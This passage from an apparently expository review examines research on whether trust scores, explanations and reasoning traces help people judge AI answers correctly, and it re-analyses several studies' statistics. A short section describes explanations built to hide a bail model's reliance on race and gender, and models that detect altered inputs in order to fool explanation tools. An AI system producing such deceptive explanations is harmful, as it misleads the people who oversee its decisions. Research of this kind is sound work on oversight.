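He and colleagues calculated the scores for three models from 2023 to 2025 on 500 questions from each of three collections. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday photos, VizWiz has questions that blind and low-vision people asked about photos from their phones, and MMMU-Pro has harder questions from many academic subjects. The results, averaged over the models, were:

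| Score | Mean for right answers minus mean for wrong ones | Calibration error, all | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity | 0.106 | 0.279 | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.501 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 | 0.254 | 0.174 | 0.337 | 0.251 |
| Average | 0.112 | 0.197 | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.343 |
| Product | 0.161 | 0.234 | 0.184 | 0.337 | 0.182 |
| Minimum | 0.149 | 0.233 | 0.173 | 0.325 | 0.201 |

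An existing plausibility score, which measures how well an explanation agrees with common sense, was almost useless as a sign that an answer was correct. It differed by only 0.011 between right and wrong answers. The "noon" explanation scored 0.88.

The paper uses the first column of numbers as its measure of discrimination, and on that measure the product beats the average by 0.161 to 0.112. But a difference between means is not the same as ranking answers correctly. The difference for the average is always halfway between those of its two components, so the average can never beat the better component, however well it ranks the answers. Four invented answers show the problem:

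| Answer | Visual Fidelity | Contrastiveness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Correct | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Each component ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four pairs, while the average and the product do so in all four. Yet the difference between means is 0.10 for both components and for the average, and 0.11 for the product. The published figures therefore don't show that the product ranks answers better than the average.

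Averaging the two scores gave lower calibration error on A-OKVQA and VizWiz, but multiplying them gave lower error on the harder MMMU-Pro. The product of two scores between 0 and 1 is never higher than their average, so it tends to be better calibrated for models that are often wrong.

VizWiz's answer key also marked some valid answers wrong. GPT-4o's explanations there scored slightly higher on Contrastiveness when its answers were marked wrong. An expert checked 20 answers marked wrong whose explanations had a Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and found that 12 were valid. One identified a view as downtown Toronto where the key listed "tall buildings".

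For LLaVA, the researchers also compared these scores with a confidence score, the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer. The confidence score had a lower calibration error than the product on A-OKVQA (0.046 against 0.164) but a higher one on MMMU-Pro (0.356 against 0.144). A score for the explanation may therefore be most useful where the model's confidence is poorly calibrated or unavailable.

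### What users did with the scores

In the main user study, each participant judged ten of LLaVA's answers without seeing the images. They saw the question, the answer and the explanation, with or without a score, and chose "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". They gained 10 cents for a right judgement, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "unsure". Participants did not know that half of the answers were wrong. For each collection of questions, each condition had 30 participants and therefore 300 judgements.

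On A-OKVQA, excluding "unsure" responses, participants who saw the product of the two scores judged 70.2% of answers correctly, compared with 59.1% for those who saw only the explanation. Over-reliance fell from 60.7% to 45.3%, and under-reliance fell from 14.0% to 8.7%.

The study also had a control group that saw a random number between 0 and 100%, with the same label as the product. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

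| Shown with the explanation | Wrong answers believed | Rejected | Unsure | Correct answers believed | Rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 91 | 44 | 15 | 118 | 21 | 11 |
| Random score | 76 | 50 | 24 | 104 | 27 | 19 |
| Product | 68 | 69 | 13 | 122 | 13 | 15 |

The random number reduced over-reliance by 10 points, about two-thirds of the reduction with the product. But people believed 15 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer correct ones, so the number only made them more sceptical in general. Their accuracy was 59.9%, almost the same as with no score. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its trust rating "reduces over-reliance" even if the rating contained no information. The product led people to believe fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones, which a random number could do only by luck.

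The gain of 11.1 points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 19 points. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than that, because each person gave ten judgements that are unlikely to be independent. The gain would probably be a little smaller in ordinary use. LLaVA is right on about 70% of these questions, and if people reacted to right and wrong answers as they did in the study, their accuracy would rise from about 69% to 78%. Someone who believed every answer would be right about 70% of the time.

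The other scores gave smaller gains. Accuracy was 62.9% with Visual Fidelity, 64.1% with Contrastiveness, 66.2% with their average and 66.4% with both shown side by side. These four conditions differ too little to rank with confidence.

On VizWiz, where participants saw only the Visual Fidelity score, over-reliance fell from 55.3% to 44.7% and accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.7%. VizWiz had no random-score group, but on A-OKVQA a random number produced a similar fall in over-reliance. The modest rise in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the score helped than the fall in over-reliance is.

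No group saw the model's own confidence either. That comparison matters for a tool that already displays confidence, because on A-OKVQA the model's confidence was much better calibrated than the product. Unlike these participants, the loan officer also has the file. She can check for herself whether it records two missed payments, so a source accuracy score might save her some time but would give her less information that she couldn't find herself.

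### The same number under different labels

He and colleagues also kept the numbers the same and changed their labels. Each label began "AI Confidence that the explanation" and ended with "is correct", "accurately describes the image details" or "rules out the other choices". The results on A-OKVQA were:

| Number shown | End of the label | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
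| Product | is correct | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Product | accurately describes the image details | 67.5% | 44.4% | 16.0% |
| Product | rules out the other choices | 68.5% | 44.7% | 13.3% |
| Visual Fidelity | accurately describes the image details | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | is correct | 61.3% | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| Contrastiveness | rules out the other choices | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
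| Contrastiveness | is correct | 69.1% | 50.0% | 6.7% |

The paper describes the outcomes as nearly identical and concludes that people responded to the numbers, not the labels. The over-reliance figures for the product fit that conclusion, since they stayed within a point of each other. But relabelling Contrastiveness changed accuracy by 5 points, almost half the size of the main effect, and under-reliance for the product nearly doubled under one label. With 30 people per group, the study could easily miss an effect of that size or produce one by chance.

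People used the numbers to judge the answer, even though every label described the explanation. If labels do matter little, people may read any percentage beside an answer as the chance that the answer is right.

Participants may instead have understood the labels and reasoned that an answer with a poor explanation is more likely to be wrong, as was the case with these scores. The study did not ask them what they thought the numbers meant. The three labels were also very similar, and all included the word "confidence", so a careless reader could have thought they meant the same thing.

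What a number describes can matter when the numbers differ more in meaning. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that people's willingness to follow a model was generally affected more by its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed than by its confidence in single predictions. That experiment compared different kinds of information, though, not one number under two names.

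The loan tool could mislead an officer when the confidence and faithfulness scores disagree. In the example of 1,000 loans, an officer who read a faithfulness score of 0.40 as the chance of a correct answer would reject or recheck the high-confidence decisions with that score, although 89% of them were right. Rating the answer and the explanation separately may not prevent this, even with clear labels, because the explanation's rating could still affect whether the officer accepts the answer. A designer could show the explanation's rating only after the officer has decided, when she starts to write the letter.

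### Does better calibration help users?

To separate the quality of a score from its label, He and colleagues compared conditions in which different scores appeared under the same general label. They report that calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy. That figure rests on four types of score:

| Score | Calibration error on the study's questions | Users' accuracy |
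|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity | 0.270 | 61.3% |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 69.1% |
| Average | 0.227 | 66.2% |
| Product | 0.133 | 70.2% |

The squared correlation between the two columns is 0.59. With only four points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that calibration is important.

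Calibration is also hard to separate from discrimination here. The product had the lowest calibration error in this study and, on the full set of A-OKVQA questions, the largest difference between its scores for right and wrong answers. Across the same four scores, that difference "explains" about 76% of the variation in users' accuracy, more than calibration does. An experiment could separate the two by stretching or shifting one score without changing how it ranks the answers.

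The calibration errors depend on how the researchers chose the questions. On the full set, where LLaVA was right 70% of the time, the average had an error of 0.109 and the product 0.164. On the study's questions, half of which LLaVA got wrong, the average had the larger error, 0.227 compared with 0.133 for the product. If the errors from the full set replace those in the table, calibration explains only about a tenth of the variation. A vendor who tested calibration on ordinary cases and chose the average would have picked the score with the larger error on the study's questions.

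### Words in place of numbers

Some participants saw a short description instead of a percentage. For Visual Fidelity, the description listed up to two details that the checking model had confirmed and up to two that it had not. For Contrastiveness, it named the other answers that the explanation supported.

| Score | Accuracy with number | Accuracy with words | Over-reliance with number | Over-reliance with words |
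|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity, A-OKVQA | 62.9% | 68.6% | 58.7% | 45.3% |
| Contrastiveness, A-OKVQA | 64.1% | 61.3% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Both, A-OKVQA | 66.4% | 67.2% | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| Visual Fidelity, VizWiz | 64.7% | 69.1% | 44.7% | 42.0% |

Visual Fidelity worked better as a description in words than as a number, and on A-OKVQA the description did about as well as the product shown as a number. The description probably helped because it contained more information. A score of 0.50 for the "noon" explanation could mean that either the clock or the shadows were wrong, and the description shows which. A false claim about the shadows is a much better reason to doubt "noon" than a false claim about the colour of the building would be.

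Gor and colleagues found something similar in their trivia tournaments, where appropriate switching was 12% higher when explanations cited specific evidence in the question. The comparison was observational, so those explanations may have differed in other ways.

Under-reliance rose from 8.7% when people saw Contrastiveness as a number to 16.0% when they saw it described in words, perhaps because a list of other possible answers makes a correct answer look doubtful.

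A loan tool could follow the more successful design by showing "the list mentions two missed payments, but the file records one". The officer could then check the payment record, whereas a source accuracy score of 0.75 would only show that something in the list is wrong.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The paper by He and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026. No direct replication seems to have come out since, but the paper includes a second user study. The scores look less useful in that study, where each participant judged the same answer three times, first before seeing the explanation, then after seeing it, and finally after also seeing a score or description.

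When people saw the average of the two scores, their accuracy was 63.9% after the explanation and 63.5% after the score. The share of "unsure" responses fell from 35.3% to 6.0%, so people made 88 more decisions, about 55 of them right and 33 wrong. The score made people more willing to decide but no more accurate. Neither Visual Fidelity nor Contrastiveness shown alone as a number changed accuracy by more than one percentage point. Showing both together raised accuracy from 54.8% to 64.2% when they appeared as numbers and from 57.9% to 64.7% when they appeared as words.

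Only the last judgement affected participants' pay, which weakens these comparisons. Some participants may have chosen "unsure" earlier to save effort, and the answers they left until last may have been the harder ones. The second study also did not include the product, so the evidence for the first study's largest gain still comes from a single group of 30 people.

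## Experiments on explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

In most of the experiments so far, people read an explanation along with the score. The explanation alone can change which answers they accept, so a trust rating either adds to that effect or has to counteract it. A useful explanation leads people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, while a merely persuasive one leads them to accept more of both.

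### Explanations added to a confidence score

By 2020, several studies had found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. But in nearly all of them the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have helped. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after some failed a screening test. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions.

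Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an exam answer. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned 5 cents for each correct decision and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, a level they could not reach by always following the AI.

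On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

These averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 2 points on the 84% of reviews the AI gets right and lowers it by 10 points on the other 16%. The net change is 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10, or less than 0.1 points, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy would find no harm.

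The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI mostly made mistakes on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

Confidence was also hard to improve on because it was already informative. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 where its confidence was above the median and on 18 of the other 25.

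### Reasoning traces and arguments written afterwards

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested the kinds of explanation people now get from language models. High school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves.

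Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four were wrong. They said whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- A second also saw the model's full reasoning trace.
- A third saw a summary of the trace by another model, similar to what most commercial products show.
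- A fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct. Another model wrote it afterwards, from the question and answer alone.
- The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
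| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4.

These figures are more favorable to traces than the paper's summary, which says that traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The paper's figures also contradict its claim that both increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lower with traces (41.9%) and one-sided arguments (43.9%).

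Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements. If these were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 2 to 27 points for the 15-point rise for traces, and −10 to 18 points for the 4-point rise in accepting wrong answers with one-sided arguments. The study therefore doesn't establish that any of the explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

Participants' ratings of the explanations are better evidence of persuasion. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and 36% when they said it had not. Yet their judgements were right less often when they said the trace had helped (56%, compared with 67%). They also said the one-sided arguments helped them understand the model's reasoning 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the traces, although the model that wrote those arguments never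 saw that reasoning. A vendor that chose explanations by such ratings would pick the one-sided arguments over the model's own traces.

### Wrong and empty explanations

Faulty explanations seem to do little to reduce people's trust in a model. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw a model's guess first, and some also saw a saliency map.

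Every guess came from the same fairly good model, but the maps differed between groups. One group saw maps of that model, which mostly highlighted the face. Another saw maps of a second model, trained on photos whose background brightness indicated the person's age, so these maps often highlighted the background too. A third saw random patches near the edge of the photo. The last two groups therefore saw reasonable guesses with explanations that did not describe the model that made the guesses.

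| Shown to participants | Average error in years | How reasonable the maps seemed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 | n/a |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | n/a |
| Guess and genuine map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and map of the other model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Guess from an AI called "Pat" | 8.0 | n/a |

None of the maps significantly changed accuracy or trust. The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the model's. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as a genuine explanation. Some participants noticed that the random maps missed the face, but one of them wrote that the ages sounded mostly right and went along with them anyway.

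The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since its intervals are consistent with random maps moving people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's. Ignoring a bad map may also have been sensible, because the model's guesses were useful whatever the map showed. But the ratings of 4.71 and 5.37 are so close that a designer could not rely on users to report a broken explanation.

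In a later experiment, misleading explanations increased trust. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, gave 162 participants classification tasks whose answers were hard to verify. Participants made a prediction, saw one from a "smart" labelling system, and could then change theirs. The system was a random classifier that was wrong half the time, and its explanations justified whatever it had predicted. People who saw these explanations switched to the system's prediction significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. They were also more confident and reported more trust.

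Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations matter most when people can't judge the output themselves, and they class the age-guessing study among the easy tasks. That classification is hard to accept, because people's unaided guesses in the study were off by ten years on average. Another possible reason for the different results is that a saliency map only highlights part of a photo, while the labelling system's explanations supported a particular answer.

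The mere presence of text may raise confidence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,730 judgements from two language models standing in for people. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, some of which came with a fluent written explanation. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. After testing a control with empty text, the researchers concluded that higher confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content. Because the judges were language models, the result is more relevant to AI systems that review other systems' work than to loan officers.

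### High fidelity with the wrong reasons

An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely while hiding what the model uses. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) demonstrated this with a bail model that relied on race and gender, which people making such decisions would regard as unacceptable. The researchers produced simple rules that gave nearly the same outputs but replaced both features with correlated ones. People with knowledge of bail decisions were much more willing to trust the model when they saw these rules than when they saw rules that revealed its use of race and gender.

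In this context, fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation's rule gives the same output as the model. A made-up version of the loan tool shows why it can be high. The tool rejects everyone from certain postcodes and approves everyone else, but the explanation says that it rejects people with missed payments:

| | Missed payments | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode (tool rejects) | 285 | 15 |
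| Other postcode (tool approves) | 15 | 685 |

The explanation matches the tool's decision for 970 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 97%. But it is wrong to attribute the decisions to missed payments, because changing an applicant's payment record would never change the decision, while changing the postcode always could. If missed payments and postcode had coincided perfectly, the explanation would have had 100% fidelity and been just as wrong.

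Only the decisions on the 30 applicants for whom the two rules differ can show which rule the tool uses. Among applicants with no missed payments, the tool rejects all 15 from the listed postcodes and none of the other 685. Those 15 people have the most reason to complain, but a fidelity score gives them very little weight.

The models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* needed a special mechanism to recognise altered inputs. Here an ordinary correlation is enough, and the vendor might be acting in good faith. For example, it might exclude postcode from explanations because the lender's policy forbids using it, then report the fidelity of the best remaining rule.

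A badge based on fidelity alone would therefore make the problem worse, because the officer already finds "missed payments" plausible and a green 97% would seem to confirm it. Before a tool shows such a badge, its designer should at least test the explanation on files where missed payments and postcode vary independently. If each were present in half of those files, the rule would match the tool only about half the time. The officer also needs to know which features the explanation was allowed to mention.

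### Arguments on both sides

A remedy for persuasive explanations should reduce acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of correct ones. Among the designs below, only showing arguments for and against the answer improved both in published figures, and only compared with showing no explanation. The combined score in He and colleagues' main experiment also improved both.

In Palod and colleagues' study, two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7, compared with the answer alone. They call this the only condition that improved both, but the summaries also improved both, by smaller amounts. The change in acceptance of wrong answers has a rough interval of −21 to 7 points, so it could easily be chance.

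People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by about the same margin with two-sided arguments (20.8 points) as with reasoning traces (21.0 points). Compared with traces, two-sided arguments mainly made people more cautious, reducing acceptance of both wrong and correct answers by about 7 points.

More caution is worthwhile only if the model is wrong often enough. Suppose the officer checks every answer she doesn't accept, a check is a loss of 1, and a wrong decision is a loss of 5. Checking a wrong answer then avoids a net loss of 5 − 1 = 4, and checking a correct one adds a loss of 1. With these acceptance rates, two-sided arguments would be better than traces only if the model were right less than about 80% of the time. The study's answers were right 50% of the time by design.

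The arguments against an answer may also contain little information. In the paper's example, the model answers a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the answer. A reader who can't do the calculus might doubt the answer more without learning anything about it. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time when they saw only that answer and 62% of the time with two-sided arguments, though these groups were small.

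Bansal and colleagues tested "adaptive" explanations, which supported only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and added evidence for the main alternative when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve; those who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

### Judging before the advice appears

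Another approach is to make people think before they see what the AI recommends. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. In one, people made a decision before seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

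When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced the share of people who picked its suggested ingredient from 64% to 48%, compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. They also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But 49% of people without any AI found it in the same cases, so the AI's mistakes did considerable harm even with forcing.

People picked the right ingredient about equally often overall, 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. With forcing, they did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases was about 72% without forcing and 67% with it. Over-reliance therefore fell by 16 points, and under-reliance probably rose by about 5, although that rise could be due to chance.

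These figures combine all three designs. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to show that asking for a decision first works as well as the other two. People rated the systems with forcing as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on average. A 30-second wait per file would add 50 minutes to the workday of an officer who reviews 100 files.

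Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested a first decision on its own and found the opposite effect. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Half saw its prediction immediately, and the rest made their own prediction first and could then change it.

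Deciding first significantly increased over-reliance, with or without explanations. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into 61%. Participants who decided first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. The study doesn't report under-reliance separately, but those who decided first agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, so there is no sign that they rejected more correct predictions.

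The age-guessing study also included a group that guessed before seeing the model's guess. Their average error was 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 for people who saw the model's guess immediately. Across the three experiments, asking people to decide first did not reliably reduce over-reliance.

The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who has already noticed bread in the photo can see that an AI that overlooked it has made a mistake, but a student's record doesn't show whether the student will graduate. The participants who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, so they had little reason to keep their own answer when the AI's was different. Deciding first probably helps most when it gives people a fact they can check the advice against.

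### Explanations that make checking cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to engage with an explanation. In Sadeghi and colleagues' summary, people over-rely on an AI when reading its explanation and doing the task take similar, nontrivial effort. An explanation can then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

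Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit the theory because they can take a long time to solve, while a proposed route is easy to check because a wrong one runs into a wall. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn by being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they saved enough effort on a difficult task. The experiments focused on over-reliance, so they are weaker evidence about whether people also rejected fewer correct answers.

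This account fits several of the other results. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study had no easy way to test an answer to the exam problems, and a long trace didn't give them one. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the highlighted words in the reviews could even discourage people from checking, because someone who read only a positive sentence might miss a negative ending.

The loan officer can most easily check explanations that make claims about the file. She can confirm "Two missed payments, in March and July" in seconds if it links to the payment record, but "missed payments: importance 0.3" gives her nothing to look up. In the earlier example, cutting the effort of a full check from 1 to 0.3 made it worthwhile even for answers that were 92% likely to be correct.

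Finding the two missed payments in the record confirms only that the explanation reports them accurately, not that they led to the rejection or that the applicant would fail to repay. Mazes are unusual because checking the explanation also checks the answer, since any route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct. Loan files offer no such proof, so a tool that makes individual facts easy to confirm could still make its user too confident in the decision.

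## Studies with pilots, clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students with little knowledge of the task. Pilots and doctors know more about their tasks, so they may be better able to use a warning. They may also have more reason to ignore one, as the doctors in Han and colleagues' study did when a highlighted region looked right.

### Machines that displayed their own reliability

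In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Wing ice and tail ice call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can cause a stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight.

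Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is Lee and See's temporal specificity, and here it came with better performance. The improvement may be because a pilot who doubts the aid can check it by watching how the aircraft responds, whereas Zhang and colleagues' census workers had no such check.

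Pilots can do worse with wrong advice than with no aid. In a 2001 simulator study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had a display that described the icing condition, nine had one that told them what to do, and nine had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. Pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than the group without one, especially if the display gave commands. The study did not test wrong confidence scores, for which the closest evidence is still Li and colleagues' experiments with city photos.

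People can also ignore a correct display. In an experiment reported in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), participants could let a drone find potholes automatically or inspect the road themselves. When bad weather made the drone less accurate than the participants, a reliability indicator showed a large drop, but they kept relying on the drone. Other groups also received alerts prompting them to reconsider. These groups detected potholes better in the bad weather, and the improvement was significant with a verbal alert, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

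Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that recognises friendly soldiers by their transponders. If it finds no working transponder, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with broken equipment. The 24 participants did a simulated identification task with aids of different reliability, and half of them knew how reliable each aid was. Those who knew were better at matching their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability. Reliance correlated with trust in the aid's reports but not with beliefs about its reliability, so a correct belief may not be enough to change someone's behaviour.

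Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), reported a cost of displaying confidence. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that a target was present. The confidence was well calibrated. On clear images, the results for each set of 24 were:

| Aid's confidence | Images with a target | Average reports of a target | Share of empty images reported as targets |
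|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% |

The number of false alarms did not rise, although the researchers treat the rising rate in the last column as a sign of automation bias. There were 18 empty images at 25% confidence and 6 at 75%, so the rates correspond to about 4.7 and 3.8 false alarms. A sensible observer would also report more targets when targets are more common. The students still made poor use of the score. At 75%, they were right on about 17 of 24 images, while someone who reported a target every time would have been right on 18.

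How researchers described the aid affected how much weight students gave the same confidence score. On unclear images with 50% confidence, students reported 15.7 targets when told the aid was an advanced system and 12.8 when told it was obsolete. A vendor's sales material could similarly affect how an officer reads a score of 0.93.

A tool also has to be informative for its probabilities to help much. In a 2020 study of weather hazards on flight paths, *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, the mean squared error of people's probability judgements fell by 41% with a highly accurate tool, but by only 7% with one about as good as current forecasts. People were still less well calibrated than the tool, and the study recommended similar research with pilots.

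### Paid diagnoses by medical students

The largest experiment on explanations with people training for a profession is by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student diagnosed 15 clinical cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions:

1. The student read a case and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses.
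2. The student predicted how much the AI's advice would help.
3. The screen showed advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right in 73.4% of cases.
4. The student divided the 100 points again.

Each group received the advice as either a single diagnosis or a set of probabilities, with or without a written explanation. Students earned more for assigning a higher probability to the correct diagnosis, and good diagnoses also increased a donation to patients.

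The abstract reports that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. The paper's main table gives larger differences. "Accuracy" here is the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis:

| | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
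| Difference | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The text below the table gives +6.0 and −4.4. These figures fit the average gain of 3.2 points that the paper reports over all cases (0.73 × 6.0 − 0.27 × 4.4 = 3.2), whereas the abstract's figures would give only 1.9. Each effect has the same sign in all three versions, and the sample is large enough to establish what Bansal and colleagues could only suggest from smaller groups, that explanations helped on average but did harm when the advice was wrong.

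The recommendation did more harm than the explanation. When students started with the right diagnosis and the AI was wrong, the average probability they gave the right diagnosis fell from 79.9% to 35.7% without an explanation and to 21.3% with one. When they started with a wrong diagnosis and the AI was right, the probability they gave the right diagnosis rose from 8.4% to 74.6% without an explanation and to 88.4% with one.

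### How accurate students took the advice to be

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how reliable students considered the advice, based on how far they changed their minds. Let p be the probability a student first gives to a diagnosis, and μ the accuracy of an AI that then recommends it. If the AI's errors fall equally on the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4).

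A student who starts at 40% should therefore move to 88% when μ is 0.734. One who moves to 95% is acting as if the AI were right 88% of the time. The average accuracy implied by students' answers was:

| | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

According to the abstract, students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. That figure applies only to correct advice, because it compares the 88.2% implied accuracy for correct explained advice with a true rate of 73%. Most of the gap was present even without explanations, which added about 4 points to the implied accuracy when the advice was correct and 3 when it was wrong. Averaged over all the advice, the implied accuracy was about 82% without explanations and 86% with them.

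Some of that increase may be justified. The formula treats an explanation as if it contained no medical information, but a student who had overlooked a high white blood cell count would have good reason to become more confident after reading about it. The estimate therefore includes ordinary learning as well as misplaced trust.

The paper's figures don't support its further claim that explanations made students worse at separating good advice from bad. The gap in implied accuracy between correct and wrong advice was 8 points without explanations and 9 with them. The students seem to have become more willing to follow all advice, as Bansal and colleagues' participants did.

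Showing probabilities did not prevent the harm from explanations. When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities gave the correct diagnosis 18.2% of the time without an explanation and 11.6% with one. Students who saw a single recommended diagnosis were correct 10.4% of the time without an explanation and 7.3% with one. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations are especially harmful next to probabilities, but the difference between the two falls, 6.6 and 3.1 percentage points, could easily be chance. Students who saw probabilities still did better on wrong advice than those who saw a single diagnosis, although they did slightly worse on correct advice.

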